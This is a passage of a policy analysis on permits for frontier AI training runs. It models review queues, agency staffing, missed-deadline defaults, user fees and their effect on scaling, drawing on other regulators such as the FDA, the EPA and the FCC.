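Writing the rules may take much longer than planned. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill would pause large training runs until the rules are ready, so under a law like it, a similar delay would also hold up training.

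The completeness check matters because S. 5616 started the office's 90-day clock when it accepted a company's notice. An office that was behind could have met every deadline by accepting notices late. The office could also ask for any information it considered necessary, and the 90 days apparently kept running while the company prepared its answer. Officials who were short of time would therefore have had some reason to refuse and let the company try again.

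If the office used all the time it had, a company would learn of a refusal 95 days after the office accepted its application, because officials had 90 days for the review and five more to send the result. A second review would bring the total to 190 days, more than twice the length of a 90-day training run, not counting the completeness check or the time the company spent fixing the problem.

### A simple model of the queue

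Suppose an agency receives λ applications a year and can finish μ reviews in that time. In the simplest model, applications arrive at random and one team handles them one at a time, in order. Reviews vary in length, but however long a review has already taken, the average time remaining is the same as for a new one. That last assumption is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

A new application finds, on average, L others in the office. It has to wait for all of them and then for its own review, and each takes 1/μ of a year, so its total time W is (L + 1)/μ. The number in the office also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each application stays, or L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

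mean time in the system, in years = 1 / (μ − λ)

The wait therefore depends on the agency's spare capacity. For an agency that can finish 24 reviews a year, the results are:

| Applications a year | Mean time from filing to decision | Applications in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 month | 1 |
| 20 | 3 months | 5 |
| 23 | 1 year | 23 |
| 30 | Keeps growing | 6 more every year |

The review takes half a month in every row. At 20 applications a year, the agency has a sixth of its capacity unused, yet applicants spend two and a half of their three months waiting for review to begin. This is because reviewers can't use spare time in a quiet month to work on applications that haven't arrived yet.

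The wait also rises suddenly. A 15% increase in applications, from 20 to 23 a year, quadruples the average wait. At 30 a year, the backlog keeps growing and the average wait never stabilizes. After two years, about 12 applications would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait more than six months. If applications matched Kumar and Manning's median forecast for models above 10^26 operations, an office of this size would barely keep up in 2027 and would fall behind in 2028.

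### Where the model goes wrong

The one-year wait at 23 applications is a long-run average that would take decades to build up. An agency that opened with no backlog would have a wait of only about three months at the end of its first year. This gives legislators some time to notice that an office is too small, but short early waits are little evidence that it is large enough.

The formula treats 24 reviews a year as reviews done one at a time, each taking half a month. A real agency would probably have several teams working at once. Six teams that each took three months per review would also finish 24 a year, but a company that applied when there was no queue would wait three months instead of half a month. Hiring more teams would shorten the queue but not reduce this three-month minimum.

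Perhaps ten companies would apply for training permits, so the assumption of random arrivals fits less well than it would for an agency with thousands of unrelated applicants. If each company had at most one application pending, none would have more than nine others ahead of it, and with one team the average wait could not exceed ten reviews, or five months. However, a company that delays its next application until it gets a decision on the last one is also waiting, and the agency's statistics won't include that delay.

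Developers also buy similar chips from the same few suppliers, so they would tend to apply at the same time. Suppose eight companies file in the week before a new generation of chips arrives. If one team reviews the applications in turn, the first company gets its answer in half a month and the last in four months, with an average wait of two and a quarter months. If the agency receives only 12 applications all year, including these eight, the formula gives a wait of one month. Companies would also file before their plans were ready to get a place near the front, which would lead to more requests for information.

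### What the testing agencies can do now

No agency reviews training runs, so the closest evidence about review capacity comes from two government bodies that test models: the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP, a think tank, considers that too little even for CAISI's current tasks. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests CAISI has around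 30 people.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about 16 a year since the government founded it in late 2023. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, or about 15 a year. These rates don't measure the most either body could do, and no company was legally required to wait for the results.

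The rates are surprisingly similar given that one institute has almost six times the money, probably because the British tests go deeper. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. An agency can always finish more reviews by making each one less thorough, so μ depends partly on the quality of review it chooses.

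Two assessments of Chinese models show the trade-off between speed and thoroughness. CAISI (2026) finished its full assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, on July 8, and published a summary nine days later. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release, but they ran only selected cybersecurity tests and estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

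Cheap tests can also understate a model's risk. AISI warned that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on how much computing testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Khan thinks staffing is a tighter constraint than computing, because running a model costs far less than training one. That is probably right for an agency with CAISI's budget, where a few more specialists would make a visible difference.

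A review before training would involve reading forecasts and inspecting a data center, so these evaluation times don't apply directly. They are more relevant to permits with checkpoints. Under the schedule in the previous section, officials would test each model five times during its run. With twelve approved runs a year, they would conduct 60 tests a year, nearly four times CAISI's average so far.

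### When testing is not the bottleneck

Testers did not determine the timing of the US government's main interventions in 2026. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that by June 25 the administration had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026), so the delay was at least two weeks. A White House official disputed that the government had approved anything, telling Axios that no permission was necessary (*Scoop*, 2026).

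Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in this decision and in the export controls on Anthropic's models. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company withdrew it, but senior officials and business leaders then argued over what to do. More testers would not have shortened that argument. A permit law could reduce the problem by naming one official who decides. S. 5616 named one, but directed that official to coordinate reviews with other agencies as appropriate, so an application could also wait at each agency consulted.

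Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, asks developers participating in voluntary reviews to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A test like CAISI's of GLM-5.2 fits within that limit but leaves only about a week for waiting and questions.

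### Hiring reviewers

Losing even a few people can also disrupt an agency this small. ABC News reports that the administration hired and fired a CAISI director within days in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House. They would be about a tenth of the office's roughly 30 staff, and probably include some of the people best able to approve other reviewers' work.

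S. 5616 would have let its new office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointments and pay. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent at least one employee for a year or more. If 50 people formed six teams of eight and each team took three months to review an application, the office would finish 24 a year, the capacity used in the queue example. It could reach that rate only if those teams did nothing else, but the bill would also have required the office to write standards, conduct studies and report to Congress.

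Freedom from civil-service pay rules helps only if Congress provides the money. Khan notes that special hiring powers bring people in faster but don't close the pay gap with industry. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies. Interesting work and early access to unreleased models may make up for some of the difference. Work on a permit queue might be less attractive, since much of it would be checking applications against a list.

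Budget proposals vary widely:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, according to Transformer.
- The draft Great American AI Act would provide $100 million a year.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger CAISI would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

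None of these budgets is for a training permit, which would add work. The CAISI provisions in the $100 million proposal would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, as the Cato Institute points out, and specialists may hesitate to leave a well-paid job for an office that could soon close.

### Two backlogs in other agencies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licenses to export sensitive technology, including advanced chips. In fiscal year 2023 it handled nearly 38,000 applications, taking an average of 38 days for each. By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, and an official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. Reuters' sources blamed turmoil inside the bureau, including staff departures and leaders who held up decisions. Nvidia had to wait for licenses to sell its H20 chip in China even after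 the administration assured the company that it would grant them.

In the queue model, this can happen without any surge in applications. An agency that can review 24 applications a year and receives 20 has a three-month wait. If it loses a quarter of its capacity, it can finish only 18 a year, and the backlog grows without limit. The bureau's experience is especially relevant because a training permit office might well belong to the same department. It would also depend on political appointees who could slow every application without changing a rule. In June 2026 the department used its export powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so AI developers already have to deal with this system.

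A company that wants to make a new chemical has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency, which normally has 90 days to review it. In 2016 Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act and required the agency to make a formal safety finding on every new chemical before it could be manufactured. Officials have said the agency previously made such findings for only about a fifth of submissions. Its resources did not grow to match the added work, and in the years after the reform it usually missed the 90-day deadline. Companies added to the delays by sending new data partway through a review, which could force assessors to redo their work.

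A backlog can also grow without any rise in applications. If an agency can finish 24 reviews a year and gets 12 applications, applicants wait a month. A law that doubled the work in each review would cut capacity to 12, leaving none to spare, and the backlog would keep growing. Legislators often add criteria to a permit during negotiations, and drafters who don't have to staff the agency may underestimate the work each one adds.

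Both agencies handle far more applications than a training permit office would, and most of those applications are more routine, so their waiting times are a poor guide to how long a training permit would take. The causes of those waits are more relevant, because a small office would find it harder to cover for staff who leave or to take on extra duties.

### Private auditors

Lawmakers could let private firms do some of the reviewing. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a gradual version of this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026). Government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, a private auditor chosen by the developer would examine each area of risk alongside the government examiners. In the last phase, two private auditors would cover each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still do a share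 of the examinations itself to maintain its skills.

ARI expects the government to have the expertise for examinations but too few reviewers as the number of examinations grows. It accepts that no healthy market of auditors exists yet. Khan doubts that the US needs one now, because private assessors are most useful when officials have too many cases to handle, and there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent.

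Khan's argument is persuasive for the next few years. The companies that would audit frontier models need the same scarce specialists as the agency, so creating a private market could take reviewers away from the public queue. A private market would be more useful if a low threshold or a permit for every run brought in hundreds of applications.

Auditors save time only if officials accept their findings. If the agency repeats the work, the audit adds a step before the decision. But officials have good reasons not to accept findings blindly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. ARI would deal with this partly by paying auditors through a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can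 come from one developer.

The Federation's proposal for strengthening Executive Order 14409 would instead use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and government contracts, and don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal acknowledges that adding another assessor takes time and resources, but for training permits, using these centers still looks like a faster way to add capacity than waiting for a new industry of assessors to develop.

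### Fast tracks

A fast track can reduce the total work or only change the order in which the agency does it. Suppose the agency can complete 24 reviews a year, gets 20 applications a year and gives half of them priority. If every review still takes half a month, the average wait across all applicants remains three months, but priority applicants wait about five weeks on average and the others nearly five months.

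If the priority half of applications need only a quarter of the usual work, perhaps because they involve small changes to an approved model, those applicants would wait less than three weeks and the others about a month, even with no priority. A shorter form therefore helps much more than a place at the front of the queue. As with the 2024 Act's short form, the difficulty is deciding which applications should qualify.

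### AI-assisted review

Reviewers could use AI to check applications for missing material, compare them with earlier ones and run tests. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, which Khan analyzes, already suggests using AI in independent assessments, and the Great American AI Act would have CAISI develop its own AI tools.

Even a modest gain would help an overloaded office. If AI raised capacity from 24 reviews a year to 30, the average wait at 20 applications a year would fall from three months to about five weeks. But AI would speed up some steps more than others. It could check an application for completeness in minutes and let the company correct it the same day, while a site inspection would still take as long as it does now. Officials would also need time to read the results and take responsibility for the decision.

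Companies can also use AI to write their applications, and one that can produce a 5,000-page safety case with little effort has less reason to write a short one. An agency that uses AI to review applications would also have to decide whose model to trust. The most capable models come from the companies applying for permits, so officials would need to check the reviewing model's work closely enough to notice if it favored its maker, or use a weaker model from someone else.

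## Deadlines, automatic approval and fees

A legislature that expects a queue of applications can give the agency a legal deadline for each decision, known as a shot clock, and charge applicants user fees to pay for more reviewers. It can also specify what happens to an application if the agency misses the deadline. This default determines whether a company that gets no answer can start training, so it matters more than the length of the deadline, although debate tends to center on the length.

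### One late application

Suppose the imaginary company applies for a permit for its 90-day run. The agency has 60 days to decide, the same limit the panels have in the Responsible Advanced AI Act. But its reviewers are busy and will need 150 days.

If the law approves applications automatically when the review deadline passes, the company can start training on day 60 and finish on day 150, just as the reviewers finish with its application. The model will already exist if they conclude that the run was too dangerous.

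Under deemed denial, the application counts as refused on day 60, which at least gives the company a decision to challenge. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives people seeking compensation a similar right. If the government hasn't answered after six months, they can treat its silence as a refusal and sue. But a court would be poorly placed to judge a plan for a model that hasn't been trained, so the company would probably apply again. If the review takes 150 days and reviewers can continue from where they stopped, they can approve the third application on day 150. If they have to start over each time, they can't finish within 60 days, and the company never gets a permit.

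The law might also set a deadline but no consequence for missing it. The company then waits until day 150. It could sue over the delay, but a court would normally order the agency to decide, not to approve. Drug companies face the same problem, and Bruce Burlington, a former FDA official, suggested that the FDA announce a new target date whenever it misses one, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Communication On Missed Deadlines Can Help Avoid Drug Review Limbo*.

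| If the agency misses the deadline | Training starts | Training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | Day 60 | Day 150 |
| Deemed denial, and reviewers keep their earlier work | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Deemed denial, and reviewers begin again | Never | Never |
| No stated consequence | Day 150 | Day 240 |

Cutting the deadline to 30 days would let the company start a month earlier under deemed approval, where an application is approved automatically if the agency misses the deadline. If missing the deadline has no stated consequence, the cut would change nothing unless the agency also worked faster.

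Local governments have to approve wireless sites, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has set different rules for what happens when they miss a deadline, depending on the kind of site. In 2009 the wireless industry reported more than 3,300 pending applications, about 760 of them over a year old. The FCC gave local governments 90 days to decide on adding antennas to an existing structure and 150 days for other sites, such as new towers. A company that got no answer in time could sue, but it did not get automatic approval. The FCC later set a 60-day deadline for modest changes to existing sites, after which an application is deemed approved. Congress had already barred local governments from refusing those changes, so automatic approval took little discretion away from them.

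An AI law could make a similar distinction. Deemed approval would be fairly safe for repeating a run that the agency had already approved, but much riskier for a company's first run at a new scale.

### How many applications would lapse

Even an agency with spare capacity would miss a 60-day deadline often. In the simple queue model from the previous section, an office can finish μ reviews a year and receives λ applications. If nothing happens when the deadline passes, the share of applications still undecided after t years is:

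e^(−(μ − λ)t)

Under deemed approval, officials can drop an application once its time runs out, which shortens the wait for everyone behind it. The share that lapses is then smaller:

(μ − λ) / (μe^((μ − λ)t) − λ)

For an office that can finish 24 reviews a year, with a 60-day deadline, the results are:

| Applications a year | Undecided after 60 days, with no default | Approved automatically, with deemed approval |
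|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14% | 7% |
| 20 | 52% | 15% |
| 23 | 85% | 19% |
| 30 | Nearly all, eventually | 29% |

Deemed approval therefore keeps the queue under control even when the office has too few staff, because companies can train without a decision if the office misses its deadline. This happens to three of the 20 applicants in the second row and about nine of the 30 in the last. Developers could make missed deadlines more likely by filing at the same time or sending very long applications.

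Before the 2016 reform, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on this kind of default for new chemicals. If the agency did nothing during its 90-day review, the company could start manufacturing. The agency could extend the review to 180 days, but it had to act to restrict a chemical. This default allowed it to make formal findings on so few submissions.

The default also left the EPA short of evidence. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. Companies had little reason to produce data that the law did not require, and the EPA had to show some risk before it could demand tests. A training permit with deemed approval would have the same weakness unless the review period started only after the company had supplied a complete file.

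The EPA could compare a new chemical with similar ones it already knew, so when it didn't object, someone had often reviewed the chemical and found little to worry about. If an overloaded AI office let a deadline pass, nobody outside the office could tell whether reviewers had found the training run harmless or had never opened the application. A law could require the office to say which had happened.

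### What happens on day 91 under S. 5616

S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill with a 90-day review before release, has no provision for a missed deadline. The bill as introduced is also weaker than an approval requirement. A developer would have had to run the government's evaluation on its model, send in the results and notify a new office in the Commerce Department, which could then have decided whether to start a review.

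The bill's ban applied only to models that the office had prohibited. If the 90 days ran out without a prohibition, the developer could apparently release its model. Read literally, the bill even let a developer release its model the day after giving notice, because no provision required it to wait for the review. The Commerce Secretary had a separate power to set timelines and could probably have used it to close this gap, for example by requiring notice 95 days before release, to cover the 90-day review and the five days allowed for sending the result.

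The office could probably still have prohibited the model on day 100. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency does not automatically lose its power to act when it misses a deadline and the law specifies no consequence. The developer would then have had to withdraw the model, and anyone who knowingly deployed it after the prohibition would have faced up to 10 years in prison. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

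A law that applied the 90-day deadline to training runs would create a training permit only if it barred every run that the office had not approved. A company with no answer by the deadline would then have to wait. If the law barred only runs that the office had prohibited, as S. 5616 did for releases, the company could start without an answer.

### OpenAI's blueprint and its rivals

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require developers to put their most capable models through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. The law would set a deadline, which the blueprint does not specify. If CAISI missed it because of staffing, hardware or other constraints, the developer could release the model without penalty.

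Khan objects that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension would help CAISI finish a review that was nearly complete, but legislators would still have to decide what happened if the extra time ran out before CAISI reached a decision.

The objection would matter more if CAISI could block a release. Under the blueprint, it could only evaluate the model and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would lose an independent evaluation, but even a timely one could not have blocked the release. If lawmakers gave CAISI the power to block releases and kept the same default, an agency too overloaded to meet the deadline would also lose its chance to use that power.

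Anthropic (2026) proposed an option in which a government agency could treat it as a violation if a developer's independent evaluator had too little time or access for a sound evaluation. The agency could then seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. This would give developers a reason to involve evaluators early, but an understaffed evaluator could delay a company that had cooperated fully.

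Two bills from July 2026 avoid the question of whether an agency's silence counts as approval. One, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The release would not need approval, and a slow agency could not extend the 21-day wait. A developer that failed to provide access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a chance to withdraw the model and comply.

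The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary temporarily suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. If officials took no further action after a provisional order, the imaginary company would resume its run after 45 days.

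The length of a deadline is also easy to change in negotiations. The 30-day limit in President Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary reviews was originally 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the White House shortened it after postponing a signing ceremony over concerns about competitiveness. The order also disclaims any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

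### Running the clock before training

Both S. 5616 and OpenAI's blueprint concern finished models. If lawmakers applied the same deadlines to approval before training, a late decision would usually cost the developer more. A company waiting to release a model may still be able to use it internally and can train the next one, while a company waiting to train has no new model and its chips are getting older. At the hardware prices used earlier, waiting would cost the imaginary company about $2.3 million to $4.8 million a day if it had no other use for the chips. In practice, it would use them to run experiments or serve customers, so the loss would be smaller.

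The agency would also gain less from extending a review before training than one before release, because there is no model to test yet. Testers can use an extra month before release to try more attacks on the model, whereas before training they can use it to question a forecast or inspect a building.

Automatic approval is easier to reverse at this stage. Reviewers could keep reviewing the application after the run began and stop the run at an early checkpoint if they found a problem, but only if the law preserves their power to do so. In the example, reviewers who finished on day 150 would be too late to stop any of the training, but they could still block the release. For a developer that planned to let anyone download its model, automatic approval before release would be much more dangerous than automatic approval before training.

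Security is the exception, because stopping a run does not recover stolen weights. The best design would probably grant automatic approval if the agency misses its deadline for reviewing forecasts and plans, but still require a completed security inspection before any large run. The inspection is also the easiest part of the review for an agency to schedule in advance, while the data center is under construction.

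### Stopping and restarting the clock

An agency can meet a review deadline and still keep an applicant waiting much longer if the clock starts only when it accepts the application. S. 5616 would have allowed this for first reviews, because the office could have delayed accepting a notice. The clock for a second review would have started as soon as the office received the request, and second reviews would also have had priority. A developer that expected to wait months for its first notice to be accepted might therefore have preferred a quick refusal followed by a second review.

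Officials can also stop or restart the clock when they ask for more information, and still report that they met the deadline. Suppose an agency with a 60-day deadline accepts the imaginary company's application on day 15, asks for more information on day 40, and gets an answer 20 days later. The decision is due on day 95 if the clock stops during those 20 days, or on day 120 if it starts again from zero when the answer arrives.

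Some pauses are reasonable, because reviewers cannot assess an unfinished plan and a company could otherwise use up the review period by answering slowly. If a drug company makes a major change to its application, the FDA can extend its target date by three months. For most entirely new drugs, the FDA's ten-month target now runs from the end of a 60-day initial check, so the whole process takes about a year.

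The FCC's rules for ordinary wireless sites are a good model for limiting abuse. A local government has 30 days to tell a company that its application is incomplete, and must specify what is missing. The clock for deciding the application stops until the company supplies it. The local government can object again within 10 days if the company's response leaves something out, but it can't ask for items it failed to mention the first time. The rules for small antennas are less favorable to companies, because an early notice that an application is incomplete resets the clock to zero.

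A training permit would need one more exception, because developers often change their plans. If the imaginary company doubled the planned size of its run on day 50, the agency could not reasonably decide by day 60. But the agency should not be able to restart the review period over a minor change to the data. The law could allow a restart only for measurable changes, such as a higher compute ceiling or a different site.

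Applicants sometimes agree to pause a review. A company seeking EPA approval for a new chemical can suspend the review period, and has good reason to do so if it expects a refusal. An AI developer would face the same choice near the end of a review. Officials could hint that they would refuse on day 60 but might approve on day 90, and most companies would agree to wait. Published statistics should therefore count every day from filing to decision, including pauses.

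### Decisions made just before a deadline

The best evidence on how deadlines affect safety comes from drug regulation. Congress introduced drug user fees in 1992, and the FDA agreed to decide on new drugs within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). In 1997, Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promises to meet these targets for 90% of new drugs, but a drug does not get automatic approval if the agency is late.

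Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA who doubts that approval regulation suits AI, studied the effect of deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. They used approval times for all drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After 1992, approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline. MM+M reported that 14% of 97 drugs approved in that window since 1993 later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

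That is a large difference, but it is based on about 14 drugs in one group and six in the other. If five of the 14 belonged in the other group, the shares would be about 10% and 5%.

The FDA disputed the Harvard study's classification of drugs. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Only 31% did in the Harvard data. Carpenter acknowledged errors in the study but maintained that its conclusions held, and said the FDA's records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem.

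A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions clustered before deadlines and linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*.

Both sides of the 2008 dispute accepted that drug approvals cluster near deadlines, so an AI agency should expect the same. The effect on safety is less certain because drugs weren't randomly assigned to early or late decisions, and difficult drugs might be more likely to reach the deadline. However, the hardest cases should often run past the deadline, and the study compared drugs approved just before it with those approved in the following months, which weakens that explanation. I am still reluctant to rely on any particular ratio because of the dispute over dates.

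A deadline does not necessarily push officials toward approval. The FDA, for example, can also meet its target by rejecting a drug or asking for more work. An official reviewing a training run might have read only half the application by the last day and see a 5% chance that the run is dangerous. There is then a 95% chance that refusing would delay a safe run. But the public would blame the official for a disaster and would hardly notice a delay, so refusing is safer for the official's career. If applications are approved automatically once the deadline passes, the official can't wait, which makes such refusals more likely.

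Rushed approvals are more likely where a refusal takes more work than an approval. To refuse approval under S. 5616, the office had to find that a model posed insufficiently mitigated risks and explain why, which would be difficult for an official who had not finished reviewing the file. Rushed approvals are less likely under a law that makes the company prove its case, because officials can refuse by writing that the evidence is incomplete. Political pressure for quick decisions, or funding that depends on them, would also favor approval if a refusal led to a fight with a powerful company.

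A short extension could reduce both kinds of mistake if the agency had to request it publicly and give reasons, and could use it only once. Deadlines may be hard to avoid because free-speech law requires prompt decisions in some licensing systems.

### Who pays the reviewers

Frontier developers could easily afford user fees. S. 5616 authorized $50 million for its office and did not charge applicants. If fees from 24 applications a year had to cover that amount, each fee would be about $2.1 million, which is less than the value the imaginary company's chips lose in a day. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a new drug application with clinical data. A smaller AI developer might need a discount, especially under a low compute threshold.

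The average drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001 after fees were introduced, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The same law also set deadlines, so the timing alone does not show whether the fees or the deadlines helped. A 2003 study by Carpenter and three colleagues found that the number of reviewers mattered more than whether the money came from companies or taxpayers.

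Critics charged that fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. The drug evidence only partly supports them. The studies of late approvals tested the effect of deadlines, and provide little evidence on whether companies' money made reviewers more lenient. The 2008 authors argued for "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times quotes them. But fee-funded staffing and deadlines are hard to separate, because Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry beforehand. This gives companies influence over how the agency measures success, even if they can't buy any particular approval.

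This problem could be worse for AI because there are few developers. If one company files four of the 24 applications, it supplies a sixth of the agency's fee income. It could threaten to delay its next run, and the agency would worry about paying its staff. An annual charge on every large developer, whether or not it applied, would weaken that threat. The agency should also collect its fee whether or not it approves the application, since a fee due only on approval would give it a reason to be lenient.

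Private auditors would have even fewer clients. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a large developer pay the firm that audits its compliance, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. An auditor therefore couldn't own shares in the developer, but it could still hope to be hired again the next year. Like ARI, Anthropic suggests paying auditors from a common fund as one possible safeguard.

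The way an agency charges also affects its speed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills reactor applicants by the hour, so a longer review brings in more money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it could recover. If the commission is late, the applicant still has to wait but stops paying for the extra work. The commission's staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of the original schedule. That is encouraging, but one prominent project with strong political support is not a good test of how the deadlines would work for a long queue of applications.

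Since 2016 the EPA has had to refund a company's fee if the agency misses its deadline for reviewing a new chemical, although the company still cannot start manufacturing. Such penalties give managers a reason to hurry, but they take money from an agency that may be late because it has too few staff. Suppose an AI office is funded entirely by fees, receives 20 applications a year and can finish 24 reviews. If it refunds a fifth of its income and cuts its reviewers by the same share, it can finish only about 19. The backlog and the refunds then grow every year. Congress could avoid this by paying for the refunds out of general taxes.

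## Whether a fixed delay slows scaling or only shifts it

A permit system that adds 60 days to every large training run could have a lag effect, where each level of AI scale arrives 60 days later but growth continues at its old rate. It could instead have a rate effect, where growth slows and the delay gets longer every year. The evidence comes from arithmetic, how developers schedule their work, and other industries.

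### When companies can apply early

Suppose the size of the largest training run grows exponentially:

C(t) = C₀e^(gt)

Here C₀ is today's size, t is time in years and g is the growth rate. Fivefold growth a year corresponds to g = ln 5, or about 1.61. If every run starts D years late and nothing else changes, the largest run at any date is the one that would have existed D years earlier:

C(t − D) = e^(−gD) × C(t)

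The factor e^(−gD) is constant over time. For a 60-day delay (0.164 years), it is 0.77, so in any year the largest run is 23% smaller than it would have been without the delay.

This result holds only if companies prepare one run while another is under review. Similarly, adding an inspection to a car assembly line delays the first car but doesn't reduce the number of cars built per day, as long as the inspectors keep up.

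Early applications could even remove the lag. Suppose the imaginary company from the earlier sections releases a new model every year. It spends 90 days on the main run, 60 on post-training and tests, and 215 on research and preparation for the next run. If its plan is definite enough to file 115 days before the next run, a 60-day review causes no delay, and a 150-day review delays the run by 35 days.

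The filing date matters as much as the length of the review. If an agency requires a final data set, or complete test results from the company's previous model, companies have to file later. They then wait longer to start training, even though the review takes the same time.

### When each model has to wait for the last

Now suppose the company can't apply until it has finished with the previous model, perhaps because it needs those test results to forecast what the next one will do. Each generation multiplies training compute by F and takes T years, and the review adds D years to every cycle. The growth rate becomes:

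ln F / (T + D)

If a company makes its largest training run five times bigger each year, and a 60-day review then lengthens every cycle, growth falls to about fourfold a year. After five years, the largest run is about a third of the size it would have been without the review. The company is then eight and a half months behind its old trend, and the delay keeps growing.

The table gives both effects across Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold yearly growth, and for threefold growth in case scaling slows.

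| Yearly growth without reviews | Lag effect: size of the largest run at any date | Rate effect: yearly growth | Rate effect: size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 17% smaller | 2.6-fold | 54% smaller |
| 4-fold | 20% smaller | 3.3-fold | 62% smaller |
| 5-fold | 23% smaller | 4.0-fold | 68% smaller |
| 6-fold | 26% smaller | 4.7-fold | 72% smaller |

The uncertainty in the growth rate matters much less than whether the delay slows scaling or only shifts it. The assumed length of the cycle also matters. If the company reached fivefold yearly growth through two smaller jumps six months apart, it would face two reviews a year, and growth would fall to 3.4-fold a year. With one 25-fold jump every two years, growth would still be 4.4-fold a year. Requiring a permit for each run therefore gives developers a reason to train fewer, larger models, even though the policy is meant to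 make scaling more cautious.

### Making each jump bigger

A developer can escape the rate effect in the same way. To restore fivefold yearly growth on a cycle of one year and 60 days, it needs a jump of:

5^((T + D) / T) = 5^1.164 ≈ 6.5

If the imaginary company's last run used 2.3 × 10^26 operations, it would plan a run of 1.5 × 10^27 instead of 1.15 × 10^27, an increase of 30%.

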